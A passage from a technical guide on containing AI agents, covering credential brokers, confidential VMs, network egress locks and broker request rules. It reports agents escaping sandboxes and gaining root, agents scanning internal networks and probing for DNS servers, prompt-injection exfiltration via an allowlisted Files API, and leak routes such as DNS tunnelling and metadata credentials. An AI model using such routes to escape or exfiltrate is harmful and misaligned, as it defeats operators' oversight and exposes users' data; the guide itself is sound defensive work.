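With the broker on a separate host, breaking the agent's kernel is no longer enough to compromise the broker, and the chance of losing it falls to 5%. Adding just one kernel, by running the agent in a virtual machine on the broker's host, gives most of that benefit. If one kernel break in ten leads to an escape from the virtual machine, the chance of losing the broker through the host is 3%. Combined with the 5% that remains even with separate hosts, the total is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95), or about 7.9%.

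The benefit of separate hosts depends heavily on how likely the agent is to break the kernel. For a weak model with a 1% chance of doing so, the broker is compromised 5.95% of the time on a shared host, hardly more often than on separate hosts. The evidence on escapes suggests that this chance is rising, which strengthens the case for separation each time an operator moves to a more capable model.

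The remaining 5% is the chance of a flaw in the broker itself. Ghosh sent large amounts of malformed input to the code in Tracekit Box that reads data from the guest or from outside servers, and found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. One could have sent a real secret to the wrong website. A second computer would not have prevented any of these flaws, all of which Ghosh fixed.

The 5% also assumes that the two failures are independent, meaning that getting root on its own host doesn't make an agent more likely to break into the broker. If an agent with root instead has a 50% chance of getting into the broker's machine, the risk becomes 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.50), or about 19%. If root on the agent's host always leads to the broker's machine, the risk returns to 33.5%, and using a second machine doesn't reduce it at all.

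Running the same software on both machines makes it more likely that an attacker who breaks into one can break into the other. In Infisical's Hetzner example, both servers run Ubuntu 24.04. A kernel exploit that worked on the agent's host will probably work on the broker's machine too, but only after the attacker finds a way to run code there. A flaw in a program that listens on the network, such as the remote login server, is worse because the agent can exploit it directly from its own host. Running different systems on the two machines helps, but it doubles the number of security updates to follow. Most small teams are probably better off patching the broker's machine quickly and running very little on it.

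A shared administrator account is a more serious problem because exploiting it requires no flaw. The administrator logs in to both Hetzner servers with the same SSH key, and the private half of that key should stay on the administrator's computer. If the administrator copies it to the agent host, or forwards access to it while logged in there, an agent with root can use it to log in to the broker. Anyone who controls the cloud account can also copy the broker's disk or open a console on the machine, so an agent that manages cloud servers should never receive permissions over the account where its own broker runs.

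The programs on the two machines need separate accounts too. Infisical's documentation for its agent proxy, which Agent Vault has now replaced, gives the agent and the proxy separate identities. Only the proxy's identity can read the secrets, and its login details exist only on the proxy's machine. If the operator mistakenly lets the agent's identity read a brokered secret, the launcher won't start the agent unless the operator overrides the check.

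### Airlock and confidential virtual machines

In every placement so far, whoever controls the computer under the broker can read the broker's memory. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by putting the agent and the broker in two confidential virtual machines on one computer. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which the processor and a small layer of trusted firmware keep the host's operating system and hypervisor out of a virtual machine's memory, even though the host still supplies the memory and processor time. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, published the design in November 2026 and cite OpenAI's escapes as a motive.

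Airlock, which adapts NVIDIA's OpenShell, uses two virtual machines. One runs the agent, its tools and any other agents it starts. The other, the Airlock machine, runs the broker, which OpenShell calls the supervisor. (OpenShell uses "broker" for a small helper process on the agent's side, which Airlock doesn't trust.) The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has a socket device for network requests and a file-system device for storage, and the Airlock machine serves both.

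When the agent opens a connection, the helper process catches the call and passes it to the Airlock machine through the socket device. The broker on that machine checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy, replaces the fake credential with the real one and opens the connection from its own network card. An agent that has taken over its kernel can bypass the helper and invent its own requests, but this gains it little because the broker treats everything it receives as untrusted and applies the same checks. The Airlock machine also refuses any connection that the agent's side tries to start. Instead, it opens the connection between the two machines itself, and the agent sends its requests over that connection.

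The difficult part was connecting the two machines without involving the host. Normally the host emulates a virtual machine's devices, so data passing between two machines goes through the host, which can read it or quietly provide another way out. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware to set up an area of memory that only these two machines can use. The firmware then stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, and neither the agent nor the host can reverse this while the machines are running. The firmware also delivers the signals each machine sends the other when data is waiting. The user can ask the processor for attestation, a signed statement of which software the Airlock machine started with and which machine it is paired with.

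The design provides several guarantees as long as the hardware, the firmware and the Airlock machine remain sound. The broker's policy still applies if the agent takes over its own kernel. The agent can't read the credentials directly, and the broker uses them only for requests that the policy approves. The host can't read or alter what passes between the two machines. The agent can't reach the activity log. If the agent found another route to the network, it still wouldn't have the credentials.

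Airlock doesn't cover physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, or a host that stops the machines. It also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy allows. A website that repeats a request's headers in its reply could still reveal a credential. The agent might also secretly pass data to a cooperating host through timing or other side effects of shared hardware; the design reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Attestation describes only the software at start-up, so it can't rule out a later break-in to the Airlock machine, which would expose the credentials.

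Airlock and a second physical machine protect against different threats. Airlock protects the broker from whoever controls the computer, including a cloud provider's staff, which a second ordinary machine does not. But Airlock's agent and broker still share a processor, so it lacks a second machine's protection against leaks through shared processors. An operator worried about both threats could put confidential virtual machines on two computers, but would lose Airlock's direct memory channel.

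Abdollahi and colleagues measured the overhead on a small development board. A signal and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds when the firmware delivered the signals and 38.5 when the host relayed them. For bulk data, the socket's throughput was 51–70% lower than between two programs inside a single virtual machine, whereas separating the programs into two containers reduced throughput by at most 13%. The slowdown matters less than it sounds because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeded the 2.5 that the board's network card can handle.

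The effect on actual work was small. Across 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The agents spent over 70% of that time waiting for the model, and Airlock doesn't affect that wait. Local work, such as running commands and reading files, took 33% longer.

Airlock is a prototype. No processor with Arm's CCA was on sale when the researchers built it, so they checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a board that imitates CCA in software. Real hardware may perform differently, and they expect it to be faster. They argue for the security claims but did not test whether an agent could break out. A version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' help.

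Tracekit Box and Airlock both run the agent on a machine with no network card, so it can reach the broker only through the channel they provide. They differ in how much the operator has to trust. Tracekit Box relies on the host's kernel, the hypervisor and everyone with an account on the host, while Airlock relies on the processor, its firmware and the software in one virtual machine. But nobody can buy the hardware for Airlock, whereas anyone with a suitable Linux machine can run Tracekit Box today.

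### The cost of distance

Every request goes through the broker first, so the distance between agent and broker delays each one. Infisical recommends keeping the two close together because an agent can make hundreds of calls one after another. If an agent makes 300 calls in sequence and each round trip to the broker takes 0.5 milliseconds, typical of two computers in one data centre, the round trips add 0.15 seconds in total. At 80 milliseconds, roughly the time across the Atlantic and back, they add 24 seconds.

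This assumes that the agent's tools keep their connections to the broker open. A tool that opens a new connection for each call typically needs about four round trips to connect, request a tunnel, set up encryption and send the request. The delay would then be 0.6 seconds with a nearby broker and 96 seconds with one across the ocean. It would be smaller if the broker were on the way to the service, since the request would have to travel that distance anyway.

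Whether anyone notices the delay depends on what the calls are for. In the Airlock tests each call to the model took about six seconds, so 300 of them would take half an hour, and an extra 24 seconds would be hard to notice. But a tool that fetches hundreds of small packages doesn't wait for the model between fetches, so the delay would be obvious.

Infisical therefore suggests putting the agent and the broker on the same private subnet, a small section of a network whose machines can reach each other directly. The two should still run on separate hardware, which is possible because a subnet can include many physical computers. The network delay between two of those computers can be half a millisecond.

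### When a weaker placement is enough

Anthropic points out that a developer using an agent on a laptop has different needs from a company that processes customers' data. The laptop probably also holds the developer's email, browser sessions and other passwords. Moving two credentials to a second computer protects only those two from an escaped agent. Putting the agent in a virtual machine on the laptop protects everything else there too, even if the broker runs on the laptop itself, so it is the better first step.

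Many developers don't sandbox their agents at all. In an informal survey of 80 people reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The survey drew on Prasakis's own professional and university contacts, so the exact figure means little. For someone who gives an agent unrestricted use of their own account, adding any barrier is a bigger improvement than choosing between the stronger placements.

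Two containers, or an operating system sandbox, can be enough if the credentials are worth little, such as a token that expires within an hour and can only read a public repository. They can also be enough if the agent reads only text that the operator's own staff wrote, because prompt injection is then much less likely. The operator should still check what else is on the machine, since an agent that compromises the kernel gets access to all of it.

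The coding agent with the GitHub token should have at least its own virtual machine, because it reads bug reports from strangers and its token can change code that other people run. If the broker serves several agents or customers, it should run on different physical hardware from all of them. Two small servers cost 10 to 15 euros a month, which is rarely an obstacle. Maintaining a second machine properly is harder, and a broker that nobody updates may be easier to break into than one behind a good hypervisor on the same computer as the agent.

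## Locking the agent's network so that the broker is the only way out

The egress lock is meant to stop the agent from sending source code or other data anywhere except to the broker. Whether an agent with root can defeat it depends mainly on where the lock runs: in the settings of the agent's programs, in the agent host's firewall, or outside the agent host.

### Inside or outside the agent host

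Proxy settings are the weakest way to force an agent's traffic through the broker, because programs can ignore them without an exploit or special privileges. According to Anthropic, the built-in fetch function in Node.js, a common JavaScript runtime, ignores the usual proxy variables by default. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw bypasses the settings with a few lines of Python that open a direct connection.

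A firewall on the agent host is harder to bypass, because the kernel applies it to every packet no matter which program sent it. An ordinary user can't change the rules, but root can. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* also notes that containers on one machine share the kernel's networking code.

An attacker who exploits the agent host's kernel can disable a network lock that is enforced only on that host. An operator who put the broker on a second machine to guard against such an exploit shouldn't rely on the agent host's kernel to enforce the lock.

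An agent with root access to its host can send any packet, but it can't control what happens to the packet after it leaves the host. It therefore can't remove network restrictions enforced in the hypervisor's networking, in the cloud provider's network, or on the router or switch that a physical server plugs into. On 9 July 2026, for example, OpenAI's outbound controls still worked even though two agents had obtained root on the virtual machine around their sandbox.

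Some of these places are harder for the agent to reach than others. simedw runs each agent in a gVisor container and filters its traffic with the underlying machine's firewall. An agent with root inside the container can't change that firewall, but one that escaped gVisor and took over the machine's kernel could. Similarly, an agent that escaped its virtual machine could reach rules on the physical host, but it would still have no control over a separate router.

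A firewall on the agent host is still useful as a second layer. It blocks ordinary programs that try to bypass the broker, and its log gives early warning of these attempts.

### How Cowork divides its defences

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is a real product that applies this division. Its local version uses a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer to run the code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes six main isolation mechanisms around that virtual machine. Two of them work outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent had root inside it. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection.

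Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, based on reverse-engineering the product, reports that the guest's own firewall had no rules and accepted everything, though root in the guest could have deleted any rules there. Another layer in the guest stopped programs from opening network connections, which root could presumably undo as well. But a proxy on the user's computer, outside the guest, held the list of permitted domains and looked up the domain names.

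Files need to be separated in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent that escaped from a virtual machine on a Mac after a single prompt was running in Cowork. It got out through a writable shared mount that only root in the guest was supposed to use. If an agent can rewrite files on the machine that applies the network rules, those rules may soon stop restricting it.

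Cowork now runs in Anthropic's cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, all traffic from the cloud sandbox goes through a proxy outside it, which the sandbox can't bypass or reconfigure.

### A worked rule set for two machines

Suppose the coding agent runs on a machine with the private address 10.0.1.10, the broker runs on 10.0.2.10, and administrators log in from 10.0.3.10. The broker is Infisical's Agent Vault, which accepts agents' requests on port 14322 and has a separate control port, 14321, for its management interface. The rules below run in the cloud provider's network and drop all traffic they don't list as permitted. TCP is the protocol that carries most web traffic.

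| Where the rule applies | Direction | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent host, 10.0.1.10 | Out | TCP to 10.0.2.10, port 14322 |
| Agent host, 10.0.1.10 | In | TCP from 10.0.3.10, port 22 (remote login) |
| The agent host's subnet | Routing | The private network only, with no internet gateway |
| Broker, 10.0.2.10 | In | TCP from 10.0.1.10, port 14322 |
| Broker, 10.0.2.10 | In | TCP from 10.0.3.10, ports 22 and 14321 |
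| Broker, 10.0.2.10 | Out | TCP to port 443 on public addresses, and name lookups |

The agent host has only one outbound rule. simedw's production firewall likewise permits only one destination, the proxy's address and port. simedw also limits each agent's bandwidth and number of connections so that a runaway agent can't overload the shared link.

Without an internet route, the agent's packets can't reach the internet even if someone later loosens the firewall by mistake. Anthropic recommends combining the firewall with the missing route. Cloud providers usually attach routes to a subnet, so the broker, which needs an internet route, has to be in a different subnet from the agent. Infisical advises putting them in the same subnet for speed, but two subnets in one data centre are nearly as fast.

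Restricting inbound access to the broker protects it from the rest of the network. Infisical's *Deployment* recommends keeping the broker off the public internet and opening its port only to the machines that run agents. Infisical's *Run OpenClaw on a VPS Without Exposing Your API Keys* also opens the control port to the agent's machine. That gives an attacker a second program to attack, so an operator should close the control port to the agent unless its launcher needs it. The same guide leaves outbound rules at their defaults, so following it protects the broker but doesn't make it the agent's only way out.

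The broker's outbound rule is loose because an ordinary firewall filters traffic by IP address and can't match a hostname such as GitHub's. The broker's own allowlist therefore has to limit which hosts the agent can reach. In Infisical's agent proxy, this requires changing the setting for unknown hosts from "allow" to "block". The change also blocks Infisical's own server, so the company's command-line tool stops working from inside the agent.

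### What the provider's firewall leaves out

The table is accurate only if the provider's firewall filters all traffic, which isn't always true. Hetzner's *FAQ* (2020) explains that its cloud firewall doesn't filter private networks, because the company considers them secure. In Infisical's example with two Hetzner servers, the provider's firewall can therefore cut the agent off from the public internet, but can't stop it from trying every port on the broker or any other machine in the private network.

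The broker's own firewall can close that gap. It runs on a kernel that the agent doesn't control, so root on the agent host can't change it. Every other machine on the private network needs the same protection, which is a good reason to keep other machines off it.

Hetzner's firewall also always allows traffic to the company's name servers and rescue system, and requests for a server's metadata don't pass through it. Other cloud providers, including AWS, make similar exceptions, so an operator has to look up the provider's list before relying on the firewall.

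A Hetzner cloud server with no outbound rules can send any traffic anywhere, but once the operator adds the first outbound rule, the firewall drops all outbound traffic that no rule permits. New rules affect only new connections, so any connection the agent opened before the lock stays open until it ends. It is safest to restart the agent host after applying the lock.

For rented physical servers, Hetzner applies the rules at the switch port, and they cover private traffic too. According to Hetzner's *Firewall* (2020), this firewall is stateless, meaning that it filters each packet separately without tracking connections, so the operator must explicitly permit replies. Hetzner's suggested general rule lets a server send TCP packets to high-numbered ports at any address if they are marked as replies. A process with root on the agent host can mark any packet as a reply, so that rule would let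 data out to a cooperating server. A safer rule permits only replies from the login port to the administrators' address.

### Paths that are easy to leave open

**Name lookups.** The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as api.github.com into an address. If the agent host can look up any name, it can leak data to an attacker without connecting directly to the attacker's server. For example, it can put a 40-character token into a single name under the attacker's domain, and ordinary DNS servers will pass the lookup to a DNS server that the attacker runs.

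simedw removes DNS from the sandbox altogether. A file on the agent's side lists the proxy's address, and the proxy looks up every other name. Some programs then need a setting that tells them not to look up names themselves. Without it they fail before they ever contact the broker, which can make the fault look like a broken network. Slipper, in *Minimum Viable Agent Security*, chooses to send the agent's lookups to the broker instead. Slipper's company sells the broker in question, but the reason for controlling DNS comes from experience: its agents had tried several other DNS servers when the network blocked them, including some that take lookups over web connections.

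Neither method helps if the provider's firewall always allows traffic to the provider's own DNS servers, as Hetzner's does. A server without a public network interface should have no route to those servers, but the operator should confirm this by trying a DNS lookup from the agent host.

**IPv6.** Most servers have both an IPv4 address and an address in the newer IPv6 system. Linux firewall rules written for IPv4 don't affect IPv6 traffic, so an agent restricted only on IPv4 may still be able to reach the whole internet. simedw turns IPv6 off on each agent's network. Hetzner's firewall for physical servers doesn't filter IPv6 by default. If IPv6 filtering is turned on without any IPv6 rules, the firewall blocks all IPv6 traffic except ICMPv6, the protocol's control messages, which it can't filter.

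Programs can also hide data in UDP, which carries DNS and some newer web traffic, or in ICMP, which carries network test messages such as ping. A rule that permits only TCP to the broker excludes both, but a rule that merely blocks TCP to everywhere else does not. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a strict default for its sandboxes, in which all outbound TCP goes through a proxy on the host that checks it against a policy, UDP is off, and ICMP is blocked.

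Cloud servers can usually get information about themselves from a metadata address, 169.254.169.254. On AWS, this information can include temporary credentials for any role the operator has given the server. An agent that reads them may be able to control other parts of the operator's cloud account without using the broker.

In April 2026, Pluto Security tested this path from inside the sandbox of Anthropic's hosted agents. *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the sandbox's settings told programs to contact the metadata address directly instead of through the proxy. The request left the sandbox, but a filter on the network gateway dropped it, so no answer came back. The filter also dropped traffic to private addresses. Where the provider's firewall can't block the metadata address, the operator should switch off the metadata service if possible. Otherwise, the agent host should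 have no cloud role, or one with almost no permissions, and its start-up script should contain no secrets.

Cloud companies offer private links to their own services, such as file storage or hosted models, and a subnet with no internet gateway can still have one. An agent in that subnet could then upload data to a storage service, perhaps into an attacker's account, without going through the internet or the broker. These links should go in the broker's subnet, where the agent can use them only through the broker.

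**Other machines.** Slipper reports that agents scanned the internal network for other hosts and tried to log in to a remote machine to make requests from there. An agent that breaks into a neighbouring machine with open internet access can bypass the broker. That machine may well host another agent that is just as untrustworthy. Docker's sandboxes can't reach each other, and simedw gives every run its own network. When containers share a machine, the firewall rules also have to cover services on the machine itself, which a container can often reach through its network gateway. Linux applies different firewall rules to that traffic than to traffic it forwards to other machines, so simedw needs a separate rule for it.

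An agent that manages cloud servers may have permission to edit firewall rules or create a machine outside the restricted network. Keeping the cloud credential secret in the broker doesn't prevent this, because the agent can make the change through the broker. The broker should refuse such requests for the agent's own network, and the credential shouldn't permit them. Similarly, a container doesn't need permission to configure its host's network.

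The network lock covers only the agent's machine, and some of the agent's tools may run outside it. In Docker's sandboxes, tool servers that a user has registered locally run on the user's own computer. In Cowork's local version, connectors to other services run outside the virtual machine, and Pluto Security found that its browser control used the owner's real Chrome browser, with the owner's logins. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for the US government version of its desktop application, states that the network allowlist doesn't govern web search or connectors.

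By default, Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that signs login requests with the user's private keys, into the sandbox. The keys stay on the user's computer, but any program in the sandbox can request a signature. An AI agent could still use that signature to log in to a server if the network lock permits the connection.

The operator may not know about every permitted destination. Pluto Security gave its test environment an allowlist with one entry, GitHub's interface. The token that controlled access listed six more hosts, all for Anthropic's own operations, including an error-reporting service run by another company. Such traffic is normal for a hosted product, but a customer needs the full list to judge how tightly the network is restricted.

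### The Kubernetes version

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines, called nodes. It groups containers into pods, and each pod has its own network address. A NetworkPolicy lists the traffic that certain pods may send and receive, and a network plugin on each node enforces it. If a cluster's plugin doesn't support these policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect.

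The rules for two machines can be written as network policies for pods. One policy denies all outbound traffic from the agents' pods, and another permits TCP to the broker's pods on a single port. A third lets the broker accept connections on that port only from agents. Policies are additive, so a looser one written later for the same pods would weaken these restrictions. The agent must therefore not have permission to create or edit policies.

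Many published designs let agents connect directly to a few outside services instead of sending everything through a broker, and NetworkPolicy is poorly suited to this. A standard policy identifies outside services by IP address, but a service such as GitHub or a model provider publishes a name, and the addresses behind that name change as the service moves traffic between its servers. A policy with old addresses blocks legitimate requests, and one with a wide range of addresses may allow connections to other people's servers, because many websites can share an address. *Caging the Agents*, the healthcare design, gives each type of agent a list of permitted services and acknowledges that the changing addresses require either regular updates or a DNS-aware controller.

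Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, compares what the large cloud companies offer for rules based on names:

| Managed Kubernetes service | Rules based on names | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google GKE | Built in, with one particular network system | At most 50 addresses per name |
| Microsoft AKS | Paid add-on | May slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod |
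| Amazon EKS | Not in its own plugin | Needs Cilium, an open-source plugin, or a compulsory proxy |

A broker removes most of this difficulty. The agent's policy lists only the broker, which is inside the cluster and easy to identify by its label. The broker looks up the names of outside services and checks each request against its allowlist. A standard NetworkPolicy is then enough for the agent, even on Amazon's service.

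Name-based rules can also reopen the DNS path. Podala Narasimha's example for Cilium limits the agent's connections to an internal gateway and one model provider, but lets it look up any name. An injected agent could leak data through those lookups even though it couldn't connect to the attacker's server. The example only illustrates a proposed design that has no test results, but someone could easily copy it into a working cluster. An agent that uses a broker for everything doesn't need to look up outside names.

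*Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a second container in the agent's own pod. NetworkPolicy applies to a whole pod, so the rule that lets the broker reach GitHub also lets the agent reach GitHub directly. The agent would have no credential on that route, but it could use an attacker's, and the broker would neither check nor record the request. The broker needs its own pod to be the only way out.

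Even then, the plugin usually applies the policy in the node's kernel, which ordinary containers share, so an agent that escapes its container can remove the policy. Kubernetes supports running each agent's pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so that an agent would have to escape the virtual machine too before it could change the policy. An operator can also reserve some nodes for agents and put a cloud firewall around them. The firewall has to allow more traffic than the policy does, because a node needs to reach the cluster's control system and download container images, but it still stops an escaped agent from sending data directly to the internet.

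### When the model itself is fooled

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled exercise to see whether an attacker could reach an agent through its user. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the file that held the employee's AWS credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 attempts with it, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

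Claude resists injected text much better than that figure suggests. Anthropic also reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. The tests aren't directly comparable, but the source of the instructions explains much of the gap. The model's defences are designed to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and in the exercise the instructions came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

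Asking the user to approve each step probably wouldn't have protected the credentials either, because the employee already believed the request was genuine and Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment hold in this situation. An outbound control blocks the upload regardless of anyone's intentions, and a file boundary keeps the credentials out of reach. Anthropic deduced this without repeating the tests with the lock on, but the deduction is hard to fault. With the rule set for two machines, a direct upload has no route, and the broker rejects requests to addresses that aren't on its allowlist. The AWS credentials would also be in the broker instead of a file on the agent host.

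The conclusion depends on the attacker using an address that the lock blocks. The network rules would allow an upload to a service the agent is allowed to use, and only how the broker handles that service could stop it.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Any of those agents could have read the instructions without a malicious email or a careless user, which is a good reason to lock down network access even for agents that seem to handle only internal text.

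### Logging in, updating and recovering

The lock restricts connections that the agent host starts. An administrator can still connect to the host from outside if an inbound rule allows it, and a stateful firewall, which tracks connections, lets the replies out. Infisical's guide for Hetzner restricts remote login to the administrator's own internet address. If a server has no public address, the administrator must connect through an intermediate machine, such as the one at 10.0.3.10. Hetzner's *How to route cloud server over private network using pfSense* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which servers are reachable only at their internal addresses and a firewall machine routes their traffic.

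Infisical suggests a mesh network such as Tailscale, which gives machines stable private addresses, for administrators whose internet address keeps changing. Mesh software makes its own outbound connections, so running it on the agent host would require an exception to the network lock. It belongs on the intermediate machine instead. Administrators' machines shouldn't accept connections from the agent host, because an agent with root may try to reach the machine an administrator logged in from.

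Updates are harder, and a locked machine still needs them quickly because kernel flaws appear often. One method is to let the broker forward requests to the Linux distribution's package servers. The usual package tools can work through a proxy, and the broker can restrict them to downloads. The other method is to build a fully updated disk image on a machine with normal internet access, start a replacement agent host from it and delete the old host. This also removes anything an attacker left behind, so it is better for agents that don't need to keep much on disk.

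An internal package server is a third possibility, but it gives the agent another machine to attack. OpenAI's agents were running code on such a server when they made their kernel escape on 19 July. If an operator uses one, the agent should reach it only through the broker.

Blocking updates can also break the agent's own software. In the US government version of Claude Desktop, an application update often changes the sandbox components. If an agency blocks Anthropic's download server, the application can't fetch the new components, and the sandbox's virtual machine can't start without them. Anthropic offers an installer that already contains them, but an agency that blocks the update servers has to distribute new versions itself.

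Servers normally set their clocks over the network using UDP, which the lock blocks. If the clock drifts far enough, the agent's tools will reject the broker's certificates as expired or not yet valid. Many virtual machines can take the time from their host. Otherwise, the broker can run a time service, but this adds one more open port and one more program to keep patched.

An administrator will eventually make a mistake in the network rules and lose access. Borecraft's *VPS hardening*, a guide to securing rented servers, relies on two ways to regain access at the hosting provider Hetzner. The web console shows the server's screen in a browser, and the rescue system starts the server from a separate copy of Linux so that its disk can be repaired. Borecraft recommends testing the rescue system before it is needed, ideally before the server holds anything important. Both methods depend on the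 Hetzner account, so that account needs strong login protection. If the agent may have caused the problem, replacing the machine is safer than repairing it.

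## Deciding what the broker lets through

Once the broker is the only network exit, the agent can affect the outside world only through requests the broker forwards. If the rules permit more than the operator realised, the broker can follow them exactly and still send a company's files to an attacker. Researchers demonstrated this on Anthropic's products, using an address Anthropic had approved.

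### The Files API case

In 2025 Anthropic gave the sandbox in which Claude runs code some network access. The default setting was named "Package managers only", but *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025) reported that it also permitted api.anthropic.com, which developers' programs use to call Claude. That address also provides the Files API, which stores files in a customer's account.

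Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (October 2025) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used this. Injected instructions made Claude upload a user's data with the attacker's API key, so the data arrived in the attacker's account. Each file could be up to 30 MB, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Anthropic at first classed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability, but later accepted that such bugs were in scope. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected.

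The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same attack working on Cowork. The test user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate with partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without needing a person's approval. That test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in another test.

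Cowork's network proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist. The virtual machine worked as intended throughout, and nobody stole a credential. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations for Claude. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because allowing an address allows every function available there.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's address. It forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. However, an agent with root access there could presumably bypass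 it, and an outside proxy that checks only destinations would let the upload through again. A broker on a separate machine can make the same check out of the agent's reach, since it already identifies which agent sent each request.

The coding agent is exposed to the same attack if it uses Claude, because it needs the same address for its model calls. Whether its broker would stop an attacker's key depends on how the broker adds credentials. Infisical's *Proxied Services* describes two methods. In the first, the broker overwrites whatever the agent put in the authorisation header, so the upload would go out with the operator's key and land in the operator's own account. In the second, the broker replaces placeholders with credentials. A request with an attacker's key contains no placeholder, so the broker may forward the key unchanged. An operator who uses placeholders should therefore add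 a rule that rejects any other credential sent to the same service.

### What a rule can check

The broker needs to start with a rule for which destinations the agent can reach, but that rule isn't enough by itself. simedw points out that a firewall entry for api.anthropic.com allows every model, operation and credential. The broker should also look up each domain name itself. simedw's proxy rejects a permitted name if it resolves to a private address, because that could give the agent a way into the operator's internal network.

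**Method and path.** A web request has a method, such as GET for reading data or POST for submitting it, and a path that identifies which part of the service it is for. A rule that permits only POST requests to the path for model calls would have blocked the Files API uploads. In Infisical's older agent proxy, however, host and path patterns are "for routing only", meaning they decide which credential the proxy adds but don't restrict requests. Infisical says the proxy's replacement, Agent Vault, can restrict a service to certain methods and to paths with a certain beginning.

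Some services use one path for all requests. GraphQL, a query language that GitHub and many other services support, usually sends both reads and writes as POST requests to a single URL and names the operation in the body. The broker therefore has to inspect the body to tell operations apart. An example in Microsoft's documentation for its API gateway blocks an operation named `deleteUser` for all but one IP address, without restricting other operations.

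The broker should add a credential only in the part of the request where the service expects it. If it replaced placeholders everywhere, a tricked agent could write the placeholder into a public comment, and the broker would publish the real token. Infisical lets the operator choose among the path, the query, the headers and the body, and calls this choice the security boundary. It doesn't search bodies that are compressed or larger than 10 MiB, and forwards them unchanged. This can break a legitimate request, but it doesn't reveal the token. A rule meant to catch confidential data in the body would miss it in such requests, so that rule should reject whatever the broker can't read.

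**Agent identity.** simedw gives every run a short-lived token that identifies the customer the agent is working for and lists what the agent may use, including which models. Infisical recommends a separate identity for each distinct job. If two agents with different jobs share an identity, it needs the access for both jobs, and an attacker who tricks one agent gets all of it. The operator also can't cut off one agent without the other, or tell them apart in the log.

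**Size and rate.** Microsoft's example also rejects requests over 100 KB. With that limit, an agent would have to split a 30 MB file into at least 300 requests, and at ten requests a minute the upload would take half an hour. That gives someone a chance to notice, but a password or a short customer list fits in one request. The limits have to differ by destination, because a coding agent legitimately sends a lot of source code to its model provider. For requests to the provider, a spending limit is more useful, since a tricked agent can run up a large bill without stealing anything.

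**Human approval.** *Rules*, part of the documentation for the agent gateway Claw Patrol, describes how a rule can forward a request, reject it or send it to an approver. The approver can be a person, a language model that judges the request against a policy, or both in turn. A model reads text that the agent wrote, so prompt injection can fool it too. People understand the context but pay less attention the more requests they see, as happened with Claude Code. Approval works best for operations that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a repository.

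### One GitHub rule at three levels

Suppose the coding agent works on a private repository named acme/shop. It has to read the code and the bug reports, push a branch and open a pull request. The table shows three rules that would allow this. In each case the broker adds the GitHub token.

| Rule | What it permits | What a tricked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Host only | Any request to github.com and api.github.com | Use all the token's permissions in every repository it covers, or copy the code to an attacker's repository with the attacker's token |
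| One repository | Any method under `/repos/acme/shop/`, and git downloads and pushes for acme/shop | Delete branches, merge its own pull request or invite an outsider to the repository, if the token allows it |
| Named operations | GET under `/repos/acme/shop/`, POST to `/repos/acme/shop/pulls`, and git downloads and pushes for acme/shop | Push harmful code, overwrite an unprotected branch or put confidential text in a pull request |

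NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) gives a host-only policy for OpenShell. It lists GitHub's two hosts and Python's package servers, and OpenShell denies everything else. The title describes an agent restricted to git and packages, but api.github.com supports far more than git. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the proxy doesn't inspect traffic allowed by entries like these. The operator's placeholder would therefore reach GitHub unchanged, while an attacker's token would work.

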